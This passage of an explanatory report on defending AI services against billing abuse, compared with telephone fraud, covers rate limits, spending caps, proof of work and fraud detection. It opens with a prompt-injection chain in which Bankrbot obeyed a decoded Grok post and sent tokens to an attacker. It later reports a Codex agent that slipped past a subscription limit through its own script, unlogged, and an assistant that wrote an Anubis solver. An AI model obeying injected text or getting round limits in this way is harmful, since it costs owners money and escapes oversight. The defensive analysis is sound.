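3. Grok translated the code into plain English and published the result. It was an instruction to Bankrbot to send tokens to the attacker's wallet.
4. Bankrbot treated Grok's post as an order from the wallet's owner and sent 3 billion units of a cryptocurrency called DRB.

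The transfer was worth roughly $155,000 to $200,000 at the time. The attacker never had the wallet's secret key. The attacker deleted the original post, so what we know about the Morse code comes from other people's accounts, but the transfer is on the public record.

For the profit condition, gaining access took about as much effort as writing a post, and the attacker had nothing to resell. A developer at Bankr said that 80 percent of the money had come back, which would leave the attacker with $31,000 to $40,000 at most. The owner recovered that money only because the attacker returned it, since nobody can reverse a completed cryptocurrency transfer the way a telephone company can cancel a charge.

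CryptoSlate argues that ordinary program code outside the language model has to provide the protection, for example with a list of permitted recipients, a limit on each transfer or a requirement that a person approve it. An earlier version of Bankr's agent ignored everything Grok wrote, to prevent this kind of chain between two models, but the programmers left that rule out when they rewrote the agent.

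## How much do rate limits and spending caps protect?

A limit on each transfer would have reduced the loss from Grok's wallet, even though Bankrbot mistook the attacker's order for a real one. Limits appeal to owners because they reduce losses without requiring anyone to distinguish abusers from customers. Owners of telephone systems could set several kinds of limit.

### What call restrictions stopped

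The simplest protection was to switch off a PBX's remote access feature, so that strangers could not use it by guessing authorization codes. The FCC held Chartways liable for unauthorized calls to Pakistan because the company could have restricted calls into and out of its PBX. But switching off remote access did not stop callers from getting a dial tone through voicemail systems, or hackers from reprogramming unused extensions.

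An owner could also block calls to foreign or premium-rate numbers. That would probably have suited a small business such as Gerri Murphy Realty, but not a company with customers abroad. Blocking only the official premium prefix would have missed every test number that Sahin and Francillon collected.

A limit on simultaneous calls slows the fraud. If a PBX allows two foreign calls at a time instead of 20, a weekend of fraud costs $7,200 instead of $72,000, but an employee who tries to call abroad on a weekday while two others are on foreign calls gets a busy signal.

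The local telephone company could block long-distance calls from a line, a service called toll restriction. The Public Utility Commission of Oregon's *Order No. 97-165* (1997) describes in detail what toll restriction missed. Ameritel and Telnet rented home telephone lines to people they assumed had mostly lost their own service over unpaid bills. The two companies remained the official customers, so they were billed for any long-distance calls. They bought toll restriction for every line, along with billed number screening, which is meant to stop people from charging calls to a line from elsewhere, for example by calling collect (the person who answers pays).

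Ameritel estimated that 75 percent of its monthly bills still included long-distance charges. Over about ten months, the local company US West billed it for roughly $96,000 of them. Only 2 percent came from calls that renters had dialled directly, so the block worked on the calls it was designed for. Most of the rest came by three other routes:

- **Calling cards (47 percent).** Long-distance carriers sold cards to the renters by telephone and charged the calls to Ameritel's line. Renters could reach the carrier through an 800 number, which toll restriction did not block.
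- **Collect calls from abroad (28 percent).** Foreign operators could ignore the signal that the line did not accept such calls.
- **Domestic collect calls (17 percent).** The carrier had to check a database before connecting one. Sometimes it skipped the check, or the local company had never entered the restriction. Occasionally the check took too long and the call went through automatically.

Ameritel paid about $40,000 for blocking in the same period. Nobody knows what the renters would have spent without the blocking, and Ameritel had an interest in showing that the blocks let calls through because it was refusing to pay the charges.

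When a call goes through because a check timed out, the check has failed open, like the sign-in page at METR. The rate limits in the AI agent gateway from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, also fail open by default. According to AWS's *Add rate limits to a gateway*, the gateway lets requests through if the rate limit service is unavailable, and AWS warns customers not to rely on these limits alone for security.

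### How a rate limit works

A rate limit caps requests or tokens per unit of time. Anthropic's *Rate limits* describes the token bucket algorithm, in which a "token" can be any unit the operator wants to count. The bucket holds at most B units and refills at r units a minute until full. Each request removes the units it uses, and the system refuses requests when the bucket is empty.

In any period T, a user can take out whatever was in the bucket at the start, which is at most B, plus whatever flowed in, which is at most rT. The most a user can get is therefore

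B + rT.

Suppose a chatbot gives each visitor an allowance of 20 messages that refills at two a minute. A visitor can send 20 messages at once, and up to 140 in the first hour or 2,900 in a day. Real customers rarely notice such a limit, because they send a few messages in a burst and then stop.

The bucket also prevents bursts that simpler counters allow. If a counter allows 60 requests a minute and resets on the minute, a program can send 60 in the last second of one minute and 60 in the first second of the next. A bucket of 60 that refills at one a second allows about 62 in those two seconds.

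Over a long period, B hardly matters and rT keeps growing. A rate limit therefore bounds how fast an owner can lose money, but not the total loss.

### The greatest possible loss

The most an owner can lose is

greatest loss = allowed spending rate × time until someone stops it.

If an account allows one million tokens a minute at $10 per million, a thief can spend $10 a minute, which is $600 an hour or $14,400 a day. At that rate, a 60-hour weekend would cost $36,000, and three weeks, the time a thief had METR's key, would cost $302,400.

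The table applies the formula to Anthropic's standard limits for Claude Fable 5.2, assuming that a thief uses the full input and output allowance at list price.

| Tier | Input tokens per minute | Output tokens per minute | Cost per day | Monthly spending cap | Time to reach the cap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 500,000 | 100,000 | $11,520 | $500 | 63 minutes |
| Build | 1,500,000 | 300,000 | $34,560 | $1,000 | 42 minutes |
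| Scale | 4,000,000 | 800,000 | $92,160 | $200,000 | 52 hours |

On the two lower tiers, the spending cap provides nearly all the protection. On the Scale tier, a thief who starts on Friday evening can keep spending until the cap stops them late on Sunday night. This would cost close to the $100,000 a day that Google reported in its worst cases, and a thief could spend more by using several models, since most have separate limits.

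Anthropic also lets an account's usage exceed its recent peak by only a fixed amount each minute. This slows a thief on a quiet account, but not on one that has just run a large job.

Owners can lower the maximum spending rate themselves. A Scale customer that normally spends $500 a day could set limits at about ten times that, which would keep the loss to roughly $5,000 a day instead of $92,160. Limits far above normal use are common because owners don't want to hit them on a busy day, and a thief can spend the difference between normal use and the limit.

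### Where to attach a limit

A limit needs something to count against, and attackers can multiply most of the candidates.

| Limit for each | How attackers get around it |
| --- | --- |
| Internet address | Use many machines, as the Storm botnet did to send spam |
| User account | Open more accounts |
| Chat session | Start another chat |
| API key | Create more keys from the stolen account |
| Tool | Use a different tool, or the same one from more sessions |
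| Whole service | No way around it, but real customers lose the service too |

If a chatbot allows each address 20 messages a day, with replies of up to 2,000 tokens, one address can cost the owner at most $1.60 a day at Fable's output price. An attacker with 10,000 addresses can cost the owner $16,000 a day. A daily cap of $300 on the whole chatbot would limit that loss, but an attacker could reach the cap with only 188 addresses, and then nobody could use the chatbot until the next day.

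Address limits also block innocent people, because everyone in an office may share one address. Owners therefore need several limits at once, with generous ones for each visitor and a firm one for the whole service. AWS's gateway lets an owner set separate limits for callers, tools and models, and a request must pass all of them. But it identifies callers by their credentials, which doesn't help with a public chatbot whose visitors never log in.

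A thief gains little by creating extra keys when the provider counts usage across keys. Anthropic applies its limits to the whole organization, and Google adds up the spending of all keys in a project.

### Counting money instead of requests

A limit on requests alone is a loose cap on spending, because the cost of a reply depends on its length. Anthropic's Start tier allows 4,000 Fable requests a minute. Without another limit, those requests would cost $48 a minute if each reply were 300 tokens long, and $1,600 if each were 10,000. Anthropic therefore also limits output to 100,000 tokens a minute, which caps the cost of output at $4 a minute for replies of either length.

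Limiting tokens works better than limiting requests, but tokens differ in price. A Fable output token costs five times as much as an uncached input token, which costs 40 times as much as a cached one. Anthropic's input limits don't count cached tokens. If 80 percent of a Scale customer's input came from the cache, the cached part would add $3.20 a minute to the $64 that the limits otherwise allow. Web searches use few tokens but are charged separately. A limit in dollars covers all of these charges. Google added such limits to its Gemini models in June 2026, with ceilings that depend on the account's billing history, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Gemini API documentation updates* (2026).

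A spending cap is hard to enforce because nobody knows what a reply costs until the model has written it. If a program checks the remaining budget before each request but subtracts the cost only afterwards, 50 requests that arrive together can all pass the check. The deployer can avoid this by reserving the largest possible cost before each request and returning the unused part when the reply is complete. With Fable, a request with 5,000 input tokens and a maximum reply of 4,000 tokens costs at most 20 cents.

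### A budget for each task

Per-minute limits are badly suited to agents, because a runaway agent can run up a large bill without making calls very fast. The accounting agent that spent $50,000 made a little over 250 calls a minute, and even Anthropic's lowest standard tier allows 16 times as many. The agent's calls averaged $3.33 each, so a $20 budget for the task would have stopped it after six.

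AWS's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action* explains the problem with two examples: an agent that retries a failing tool all night, and one that places a series of orders that are each below the approval threshold. Every single request is legitimate, and only the total is wrong. In *AGENTCOST07-BP01*, AWS's advice on automated cost controls, the company recommends three budgets, all of which the system should check before each call:

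1. A budget for each cycle of the agent's loop catches one enormous call.
2. A budget for each task catches an agent that keeps going without finishing.
3. A budget for each day catches an attacker who starts many small tasks.

AWS also recommends enforcing these budgets outside the agent, so that nobody can persuade the agent to ignore them. In the Codex incident, which the developer described in *My codex session hit its subscription limit*, an agent got around a limit without any attacker. The subscription limit stopped the Codex session, but not the program the session wrote to call the paid service directly. That program, which could switch between OpenAI and Google, made 1,917 requests to OpenAI in a day, and none of them appeared in Codex's own log. Like the renters in Oregon with their calling cards, it used a route that the block didn't cover. A limit on the key itself would have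 applied to any program that used it.

Budgets that are too tight stop legitimate work. Similarly, limits on output length in the *SkillBloat* experiments sometimes prevented agents from finishing. AWS suggests slowing agents down as the daily budget runs low and stopping only the sessions that are clearly out of control.

### Which providers stop at the cap

A spending cap stops the service at a set amount, while an alert only sends a message. Setting names often don't make this difference clear. By late 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google offered hard caps, but Amazon and Microsoft left customers to build their own. The last column shows how much a thief spending $10 a minute could add to the bill during the delay.

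| Provider | What happens at the limit | Delay | Extra loss at $10 a minute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Service stops until the next month | No published figure | Unknown |
| OpenAI | Service stops, if the customer has switched on enforcement | Short, no published figure | Small |
| Google (Gemini API) | Service stops until the next month | About 10 minutes | $100 |
| Amazon (Bedrock) | Alert only | Up to about a day | $14,400 |
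| Microsoft (Azure OpenAI) | Alert only | No published figure | Unknown |

**Anthropic** gives each standard tier the monthly cap shown earlier, and customers can set a lower one. Large customers with custom contracts have no monthly cap. A limit on the default workspace, which customers use if they haven't set up others, may not count some usage, including Anthropic's hosted agents. The limit for the whole organization does count that usage.

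In 2024, **OpenAI** introduced caps for individual projects and rejected requests above them. The programmer Willison (2024) welcomed the chance to publish a demo without risking bankruptcy if it became popular. OpenAI later turned the caps into alerts. The developer in the Codex incident had set a limit of $600 and received a July bill of $812.47. OpenAI brought back hard limits on July 22, three days after the agent's burst of spending, according to Baker's *Google shipped hard monthly spend caps for AI agents* (2026). OpenAI's *Spend limits* tells customers to switch on "Enforce a hard limit", because otherwise the service keeps running after they reach the set amount. Even with it on, spending can slightly exceed the limit.

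Google stops accounts on the lowest paid tier of its Gemini API at $250 a month, those on the next tier at $2,000, and the largest at $20,000 to $100,000 or more. Google's *Billing* warns that agent sessions can overrun the caps that customers set for individual projects, and customers pay for whatever they use during the ten-minute delay. PPC Land's *Google finally adds Gemini API spend caps after billing chaos hit devs* mentions a developer who reported that charges grew by $200 in 20 minutes after every key was gone, the same $10 a minute as in the example.

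Google Cloud offers spending caps for four services, including Gemini. *Manage spend cap budgets* explains that these caps rely on quick estimates at list price, because actual costs can take more than 24 hours to appear in reports. An owner who watches only the billing page may therefore see charges more than a day late.

Amazon updates the billing data behind its budget alerts at least once a day, so an alert can come a day late. Customers who want a hard stop on spending in Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting models, have to build one. *Governing Amazon Bedrock Costs*, on Amazon's customer help site AWS re:Post, describes a small program that blocks a team's access when a budget alert arrives, so it has the same delay. *How to enforce per-user spending limits on Amazon Bedrock*, also on re:Post, describes a faster design that estimates costs from logs within seconds and, every five minutes,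 blocks users who are over their limits, for about $15.50 a month. Baker notes that in August Amazon added limits for individual agent runs on its separate agent platform.

Microsoft acknowledged in May 2026 documentation that OpenAI offers optional hard limits and that Microsoft's own version of the service does not. Its customers can set a budget alert to trigger a program that cuts off access, but they have to write the program themselves.

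The size of the cap matters as much as whether it exists. A physician who built a medical app with an AI coding agent reported about $6,700 in unauthorized charges after the agent put a Gemini key into the app's public code. In *Security post-mortem & suggestion*, the physician asks that AI coding tools suggest billing caps to beginners. Google would now cut off an account on its lowest paid tier at about $250 in charges.

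### From a bill to an outage

Once abuse exhausts a spending cap, the customer loses service instead of more money. When an Anthropic customer reaches the monthly cap, requests fail until the first day of the next month unless the customer obtains a higher limit. On Google's prepaid plan, all keys in all projects stop working when the balance reaches zero.

Some attackers want to cause this shutdown. A 100-turn chat costs about $2.50 at Fable's prices with caching, so 200 chats would use up a Start customer's $500 monthly cap. An attacker who ran them on the second of the month could shut down a shop's chatbot, and everything else that depends on the account, for about four weeks. Without the cap, the chatbot would keep running, but the shop would face a growing bill.

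Caps can also cut off a customer by mistake. In *429 RESOURCE_EXHAUSTED "monthly spending cap exceeded" despite cap set to ¥20,000*, a Gemini user reported that Google had blocked a project for 15 hours although its spending was ¥9,089, less than half the cap. The block began on August 31 and continued into September, when a monthly cap should have reset. This is one user's account, but a mistake like this is a reason a business with paying customers may prefer an alert to a cap.

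Owners can limit the outage that follows when an attacker uses up a spending cap. They can give the public chatbot its own project and cap, so that an attack on it leaves internal tools running. They can also set the cap over a shorter period. An attacker can use up a $3,000 monthly cap in an afternoon and close the service for weeks, whereas a service with a $100 daily cap returns the next morning. An attacker who comes back every day can still cost the owner $3,000 over a month, but the owner has time to respond after the first day. The caps that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google offer are monthly, so the owner usually has to build a daily one.

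The third way is to offer a worse service instead of none. Jamf, a software company, gives each engineer a daily budget for Claude models on Bedrock. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Tokenomics at scale* describes how Jamf's system blocks the expensive Opus model at 80 percent of the budget and the mid-priced Sonnet at 100 percent, but never the cheap Haiku. A shop could switch its chatbot to a cheaper model in the same way. An attacker could then make the answers worse and would still spend the shop's money, but more slowly.

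Lifting a spending cap during an attack can leave the owner worse off. On Google Cloud, if an owner lifts a cap by hand without also raising the amount, the cap does not stop spending again that month. An owner who does this to restore service before finding the stolen key lets the thief spend without a cap until the first of the next month.

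## Can proof of work or other entry costs keep abusers out?

A spending cap that stops an attacker also stops everyone else. An owner can also charge for each request, an amount small enough that a customer hardly notices it but large enough to discourage someone who sends thousands. Even a tiny charge per email would have wiped out the Storm botnet's income from spam. Proof of work requires computing time instead of money, because a visitor's computer has to solve a puzzle before the server accepts its request.

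### A hash puzzle

A hash function turns a text of any length into a number of fixed length. Anyone can compute it quickly, but nobody can tell in advance which text will give a particular result. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 256 bits (zeros and ones). A puzzle that uses it takes four steps:

1. The server sends the visitor's computer a challenge, which is a random string of characters.
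2. The computer adds a number to the end of the challenge and computes the hash.
3. If the first k bits of the hash are not all zeros, the computer tries another number.
4. When a number works, the computer sends it back, and the server computes one hash to check it.

The security researcher Ormandy gives an example in *Anubis* with k = 16. For the challenge 5d737f0600ff2dd, a short program took 17 milliseconds to find that adding 47224 gives a hash starting with 16 zeros.

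Each try succeeds with a probability of 1 in 2^k, so a solution takes 2^k tries on average, or 65,536 for k = 16. About one visitor in twenty needs more than three times the average. Each extra bit doubles the work, but *What is proof-of-work?* (2018) points out that checking a solution still takes a single hash. As *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) explains, a server can wait for a valid solution before it commits any resources. A chatbot's owner could likewise call the model only after the visitor has solved the puzzle.

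### From junk mail to Hashcash

*Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail* (Dwork and Naor, 1992) proposed an early form of proof of work, in which a sender's computer would have to compute a "pricing function" for each email. The function had to be moderately hard to compute and easy to check, for example taking ten seconds to compute and a hundredth of a second to check. Solving many at once could not reduce the work per email. The input combined the message, the time and the recipient, so a solution for one email was useless for another.

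The puzzles in "Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail" came from number theory. In one, the sender had to find a square root modulo a large prime, which takes many multiplications, while the recipient could check the answer with one. The scheme also accommodated honest people who send a lot of mail. Recipients could list friends and mailing lists whose messages they accepted without a puzzle, and bulk senders could pay a fee to an agent who knew a secret shortcut.

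Adam Back proposed the hash version, Hashcash, in 1997 without knowing of the earlier work. It needs no secret and no central authority. The sender includes the recipient's address and the date in the puzzle, and the recipient keeps a list of used solutions. Because an email sender can't wait for a challenge, the sender picks the starting text. Back warns in *Hashcash* (2002) that an attacker could therefore spend a year preparing solutions that all become valid on the same day. A server in live contact with its visitors, such as a chatbot, avoids this by issuing a fresh challenge. It can also make the puzzles harder when traffic is heavy and drop them when traffic is light.

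### Why one price for everyone failed

In *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work*, Laurie and Clayton (2004) calculated in two ways how hard a proof-of-work puzzle for email should be. They estimated that the average computer sent about 60 legitimate emails a day, not counting mailing lists.

Their first calculation assumed that spammers buy their own computers. A machine cost at most $1 a day, including electricity and its internet connection. At the going rate of 0.005 cents per email, a spammer had to send 20,000 emails a day from each machine to break even. A day has 86,400 seconds, so a puzzle that took 4.3 seconds per email would limit a machine to about that number, leaving no profit. However, spammers had once charged 0.1 cents per email, and puzzles might push the price back up. At that price, a spammer could cover costs and earn $1 a day per machine by sending only 2,000 emails, so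 the puzzle would have to take 43 seconds.

The second calculation assumed that spammers use hijacked computers. If they control a million of them, cutting spam to 1 percent of legitimate email means limiting each machine to 250 emails a day. To enforce that limit, the puzzle for each email must take 346 seconds to solve.

A limit of 250 emails a day is only about four times what the average computer sent. Laurie and Clayton thought the margin under the 2,000 limit would shrink to about eight times because spammers would buy fast machines. They also examined one day's email from about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider. Many people switch on a computer shortly before they send their mail, so the hourly limit matters most to them. The stricter limit would have held up 13 percent of legitimate senders, and the looser one 5 percent.

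The figure of a million hijacked machines and the return of old prices were guesses, but the margins are so thin that somewhat more favorable guesses would not make the scheme work. Laurie and Clayton wanted a gap of many orders of magnitude between what honest senders do and what spammers can do. Charging money looked no better, since by the estimate on their slides, one cent per email would have cost $91 billion a year.

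### Charging strangers more

Back objected that the calculation ignored schemes that require proof of work only for a first contact. Laurie (2004) replied in *Proof-of-work analysis* that the paper tested pure proof of work, and that the exceptions would add many complications.

In *When Proof of Work Works*, Liu and Camp (2006) accepted the figures in an earlier version of Laurie and Clayton's paper and made the difficulty of the puzzle depend on the sender's reputation. A newcomer has to solve a 350-second puzzle for each email, while a sender with a clean record solves a 10-second one. When a filter flags an email as spam, the sender's next 14 emails each require a 350-second puzzle. In a simulation where the filter caught 99 percent of spam and wrongly flagged 1 percent of honest email, spammers spent an average of 349 seconds per email and honest senders 52.

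Honest senders average well over 10 seconds of computing per email because one wrong flag raises the time for each of the next 14 emails to 350 seconds. The chance that the filter has wrongly flagged at least one of an honest sender's last 14 emails is 1 − 0.99^14, or 13 percent, so the average is 0.13 × 350 + 0.87 × 10, or about 54 seconds. Someone who sends 60 emails a day would need about 54 minutes of computing.

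The scheme works only with a filter that is right 99 percent of the time, a figure that came from companies selling filters. A recipient with such a filter could delete the flagged email. Puzzles would still help honest strangers. Liu (2007), in *The Economics of Proof-of-Work*, cites an estimate that 30 percent of email came from addresses nobody had seen before and that more than 95 percent of it was malicious. A filter has to block these strangers or let some spam through, but honest strangers could get their email delivered by solving a puzzle.

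Email ended up relying on filters and reputation services anyway. Liu admits that the model assumes everyone adopts proof of work at once, which rarely happens. Microsoft's version, Penny Black, needed a central server, which could have let Microsoft see who was writing to whom. Clayton recalls in *Proof of Work is the worst way to do a BlockChain* that Bill Gates was promising at the time that the spam problem would end within months, once Penny Black caught on.

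### The price of an AI reply

The same calculation comes out worse for AI. Suppose an hour of processor time costs five cents, close to the four cents that Laurie and Clayton's $1 a day implies. A model reply that costs the owner one cent, which is 250 output tokens at Fable's price, then equals 12 minutes of work. A customer who wants to know where a parcel is will not wait that long for each answer.

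Less work is enough to make reselling unprofitable. A reseller who charges 10 percent of the list price earns a tenth of a cent from that reply, which 72 seconds of processor time at five cents an hour would wipe out. Even 72 seconds is a long wait for a customer, and customers would wait much longer because their browsers solve puzzles more slowly. Zakaria (2026), in *Who does Anubis actually stop?*, assumes that a browser script tries about half a million hashes a second and a program written for the purpose about 50 million. The table applies those rough speeds and the same hourly rate.

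| Zero bits | Average tries | Customer's browser | Abuser's program | Abuser's cost for a million solutions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 65,536 | 0.13 seconds | 0.0013 seconds | $0.02 |
| 20 | 1 million | 2 seconds | 0.02 seconds | $0.29 |
| 25 | 34 million | 67 seconds | 0.7 seconds | $9.32 |
| 30 | 1.1 billion | 36 minutes | 21 seconds | $298 |
| 35 | 34 billion | 19 hours | 11 minutes | $9,544 |

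If each reply costs the owner one cent, a million replies cost $10,000. To make an abuser pay about as much, the owner would need a puzzle that takes a customer's browser 19 hours to solve.

Differences in hardware can widen the gap further. A modern graphics card computes billions of SHA-256 hashes a second, while old phones are much slower. Laurie and Clayton noted that work taking ten seconds on a desktop of their day could take an hour or more on a handheld Palm Pilot. Puzzles that depend on memory speed narrow the range, and by their account the best kept the slowest machine within a factor of four of the fastest. But even if every device were equally fast, twelve minutes would still be too long.

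Proof of work costs abusers nothing if they solve the puzzles on hijacked computers. Laurie and Clayton pointed out that a hijacked machine could do this in the background at low priority without its owner noticing. A thief with stolen cloud credentials can also solve the puzzles on the victim's processors.

A puzzle therefore can't price out someone who wants the answer, and it barely slows someone who wants to run up the bill. Using up a Start customer's $500 monthly cap would take 200 long chats, or 20,000 messages in total. Solving a 20-bit puzzle for each message would take the attacker about seven minutes of processor time, worth less than a cent.

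Puzzles work better against people who try many targets and expect most attempts to fail. A simple script that checks a million addresses for open chatbots and has to solve a 20-bit puzzle at each would need 24 days at browser speed. A purpose-built solver would cut that to about six hours, but the script's author would first have to write or find one, and an author with easier targets elsewhere may move on instead.

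### Anubis and the crawlers

Proof of work came back in 2025 as a defence against AI companies' crawlers, programs that collect web pages in bulk. Search engines also crawl, but they send visitors in return. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) cites figures from the network company Cloudflare for mid-2025: Google's crawler fetched about 14 pages for each visitor it sent to a site, OpenAI's 1,700 and Anthropic's 73,000. The traffic can also take a site down. Duke University Libraries' catalogue normally receives about one request a second from people using it, and it stopped working when more than 40 a second were arriving.

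Xe Iaso, a programmer whose own server was struggling with such crawlers, released a free program called Anubis in January 2025. It sits in front of a website and gives a hash puzzle to any visitor whose software identifies itself as a browser, as most AI crawlers' software does. A solution is valid for a week. Iaso's *Block AI scrapers with Anubis* attributes the program's success mainly to most crawlers being unable to run the script that contains the puzzle, and little to the computation the puzzle requires. Anubis lets through any crawler that can run the script.

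The results were good at first. In a forum thread, *Traffic management and bot protection for the OAPEN Library and DOAB*, someone from the journal sites Journal.fi and Edition.fi reported 60 to 70 percent less traffic and no complaints from blocked visitors. Duke's sites became much faster. GNOME, a free software project, also reported good results, though it later switched to commercial filtering from Fastly. These are before-and-after reports from site owners, with no comparison group, and people who can't get into a website often leave without complaining. The journals now have to explain the drop in visitor numbers to funders, because some of their funding depends on those numbers.

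Crawlers adapted within months. In August 2025 the code-hosting site Codeberg reported that they had learned to solve the puzzles, though it praised Anubis for the time it had bought. Ormandy calculated the cost of solving them. The default puzzle has 16 bits, and a free cloud machine tries about two million hashes a second, so one solution for each of 11,508 protected sites takes about six minutes. Each solution then opens its site for a week. (Ormandy used the number of people who had starred Anubis on GitHub as a stand-in for the number of sites.)

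By 2026 a crawler's owner could have an AI assistant write the solver. When Anubis blocked Zakaria's assistant from the Linux kernel's mailing list archive, the assistant wrote a program that solves the puzzle, imitates a Chrome browser's connection and opens a real browser if those methods fail.

Proof of work continues to burden ordinary visitors. Anubis shuts out people who use text-only browsers, have turned off JavaScript, or own a machine too old for a modern browser. Iaso acknowledged this from the start and was unhappy about it. Duke warns that people on old browsers or outside its network are more likely to be blocked by mistake, and promises to reply to most problem reports within five business days. Zakaria calls the puzzle a "regressive tax" because slow phones wait longest, and estimates that ten million puzzles a day, at two seconds each, would use up about 230 years of human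 time every year, though nobody knows the real number of puzzles.

While visitors wait, Techaro's Anubis shows them a page titled *Making sure you're not a bot!*. The page describes the puzzle as a hack and a "good enough" placeholder until the developers get better at recognizing automated browsers.

Anubis protects a chatbot less well than a library website because it grants a week's access for solving one puzzle. That is reasonable for a library, whose pages cost almost nothing to serve. A chatbot's owner would have to pay for a week of replies, so they would need to require a new puzzle every few messages or cap the spending on each pass.

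### CAPTCHAs, accounts and deposits

A CAPTCHA asks for a little human effort, such as picking out the pictures with traffic lights. It depends on tasks that are easy for people and hard for programs, and such tasks are running out. *Clear Human Web* (2026) reports that one program passes every challenge of reCAPTCHA v2, Google's picture test, in no more attempts than a person needs. It also cites a test in which defences of this kind were broadly ineffective against seven solving services and six AI agents.

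*NGCaptcha* (2025) tried to make proof of work viable by putting a hash puzzle of one or two seconds before a picture test based on optical illusions, which it expected AI to struggle with for a considerable time. Its experiment showed that the server refused scripts that skipped the hash puzzle, but provided little evidence about scripts that solve it. Picture tests also take up honest visitors' time and are a serious obstacle for people who can't see well.

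Requiring an account hinders abusers more if opening one takes some effort. The volunteers behind the programming language Haskell had a person approve every new account on their code site. *Placing GitLab behind Anubis* reports that this added "considerable friction" for contributors and worked less and less well against crawlers, so the volunteers began considering proof of work.

Phone number verification is a common alternative, but texting codes to visitors exposes the owner to SMS pumping. A shop that protects its chatbot this way could spend several cents on text messages to save one cent on the model. The check also excludes people without their own phone and deters those who don't want to give a shop their number to ask about opening hours.

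A deposit protects the owner if it covers the most that an account can use. If each visitor puts down $5 and the owner cuts off the account after $5 of use, an abuser can't cost the owner anything, however many accounts they open. With a deposit of $1 and the same limit, each account can still cost the owner $4. Honest customers get their money back, but they need a way to pay and $5 to spare, and they have to trust the owner not to call them abusers and keep it. Few people would do that to ask about a parcel, but it is much more reasonable for a service that gives developers access to a model.

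### Anonymous tokens and payment per request

An anonymous access token lets visitors prove something about themselves without giving a name. An issuer that already knows the user, such as a phone maker, gives the user's device a batch of signed tokens. Any website can verify the signatures, but nobody can trace them back to the user. *Clear Human Web* proposes that a person vouch for every browser, and that the browser use up one proof at each site that asks for it. The design also limits how many identities one person can hold on a site.

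An attacker who can easily rent 10,000 internet addresses would find it harder to get proofs of personhood from thousands of people. Some people would probably sell theirs, though, and a real person can still hand a proof to a program. The requirement would also lock out people who have no approved device or nobody to vouch for them.

Charging for each request is the strongest entry cost, because whoever uses the model also pays for it. The cryptocurrency company Coinbase introduced a protocol for this, x402, in 2025. When a program sends a request, the server replies with a price and the web's long-unused error code 402, "Payment Required". The program resends the request with a small cryptocurrency payment, and the server checks the payment before doing the work. If the price covers the cost, the owner doesn't lose money when an attacker sends many requests.

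An agent's owner can't quote an exact price in advance, but could collect the maximum first and refund what the task doesn't use. For a task with a $20 budget, the user would have to deposit $20. However, a thief can pay with somebody else's money. A program that can spend its owner's money unattended is a target, as the theft from Grok's wallet showed.

For a shop's support chat, the larger obstacle is commercial. Businesses paid for 800 numbers so that people would call without thinking about the cost, and a free chat window serves the same purpose. Charging a cent per question would drive away freeloaders, but also customers who have no cryptocurrency wallet and many who do but object to paying to ask where their parcel is.

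## How is fraudulent use detected, and how well does detection work?

Puzzles and payments burden every visitor because the owner can't tell customers from abusers. Telephone carriers spent decades learning to use call records to tell the two apart, and their researchers published enough to show how often the methods make mistakes.

### Thresholds and lists of bad numbers

The simplest detection rule raises an alert when call records cross a threshold, such as a certain number of long calls from one line to one country within an hour. *Fraud Detection in Telecommunications* (Becker, Volinsky and Wilks, 2009), written by three AT&T statisticians, explains why the company outgrew such rules. A threshold low enough to catch fraud on a small shop's line routinely triggers false alerts for a large business. AT&T added separate thresholds for each hour, weekday and country until one system had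 about 30,000 of them, but it still applied the same thresholds to every customer.

Fraudsters also worked out the thresholds, which they could infer from when AT&T cut them off. They kept calls short at first and lengthened them after going unnoticed for a while. With hourly checks, fraud also runs for half an hour on average before the next check.

Lists of numbers that fraudsters had called before were simple but among AT&T's best detectors. These lists work only while fraudsters keep calling the same numbers.

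### A profile for each account

When a thief cloned a cellular phone, the owner's calls and the thief's appeared on the same account. Carriers could quickly check for calls that overlapped and for pairs of calls that one person could not have made, such as one from New York and another from Los Angeles 20 minutes later. The alarms were usually correct, but the checks missed many thefts, especially from people who rarely used their phones.

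Fawcett and Provost (1997), in *Adaptive Fraud Detection*, built a system for the telephone company NYNEX that compared each customer with that customer's own past:

1. For each account with known fraud, a program searched for rules that separated the thief's calls from the owner's, such as "a call from the Bronx at night is probably fraudulent".
2. From 3,630 rules that applied to more than one account, it selected 99 that together covered the accounts.
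3. It turned the rules into monitors, which measured how much each customer normally made calls of that kind over 30 days without fraud.
4. A final program kept the 11 most useful monitors, weighted their results and raised an alarm if the total was high enough.

Suppose a customer averages five minutes of calls a night from the Bronx, with a standard deviation (a measure of the usual variation) of two minutes. A night with 15 minutes scores (15 − 5) / 2 = 5, which is very unusual. The same 15 minutes might score zero for someone who lives in the Bronx and calls from home every evening.

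Fawcett and Provost tested the system on 5,000 account-days (one account's calls on one day), a fifth of which contained fraud. They assumed that a false alarm costs $5 in analyst time and each missed minute of fraud costs 40 cents.

| Detector | Days judged correctly | Cost of the errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No alarms at all | 80% | $18,111 |
| Overlapping calls and impossible journeys | 82% | $17,578 |
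| Unusually heavy use | 85% | $6,938 |
| Thirteen methods designed by hand | 88% | $6,557 |
| Learned profiles | 91% | $5,403 |
| Learned profiles and the thirteen methods | 91% | $5,078 |

Checking for unusually heavy use cut costs by 62 percent compared with doing nothing, and the learned profiles cut them by 70 percent. Most of the benefit therefore came from a check that any owner of an AI account could copy. But its false alarms fall on a company's heaviest users, who are often its best customers, and $5 per false alarm probably understates the cost of annoying them.

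### Scoring each call as it happens

A daily check lets a thief use the line until the end of the day. *Detecting Fraud in the Real World*, by Cahill, Lambert and colleagues, describes a system that checks every call against a short statistical profile of the account, called a signature. AT&T began work on similar signatures in 1995. Its version took about 500 bytes per customer and summarized how often, at what hours and for how long the customer called, and which countries and numbers they called.

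After each call, the system updates the signature with a weighted average:

new value = (1 − w) × old value + w × latest call.

Suppose w, the weight given to the newest call, is 0.05 and a customer makes 2 percent of calls at night. One more night call raises the figure to 0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 100 = 6.9 percent, and each daytime call afterwards lowers it by a twentieth of its current value. The signature therefore adapts as a customer's habits change, without the carrier having to look up old calls.

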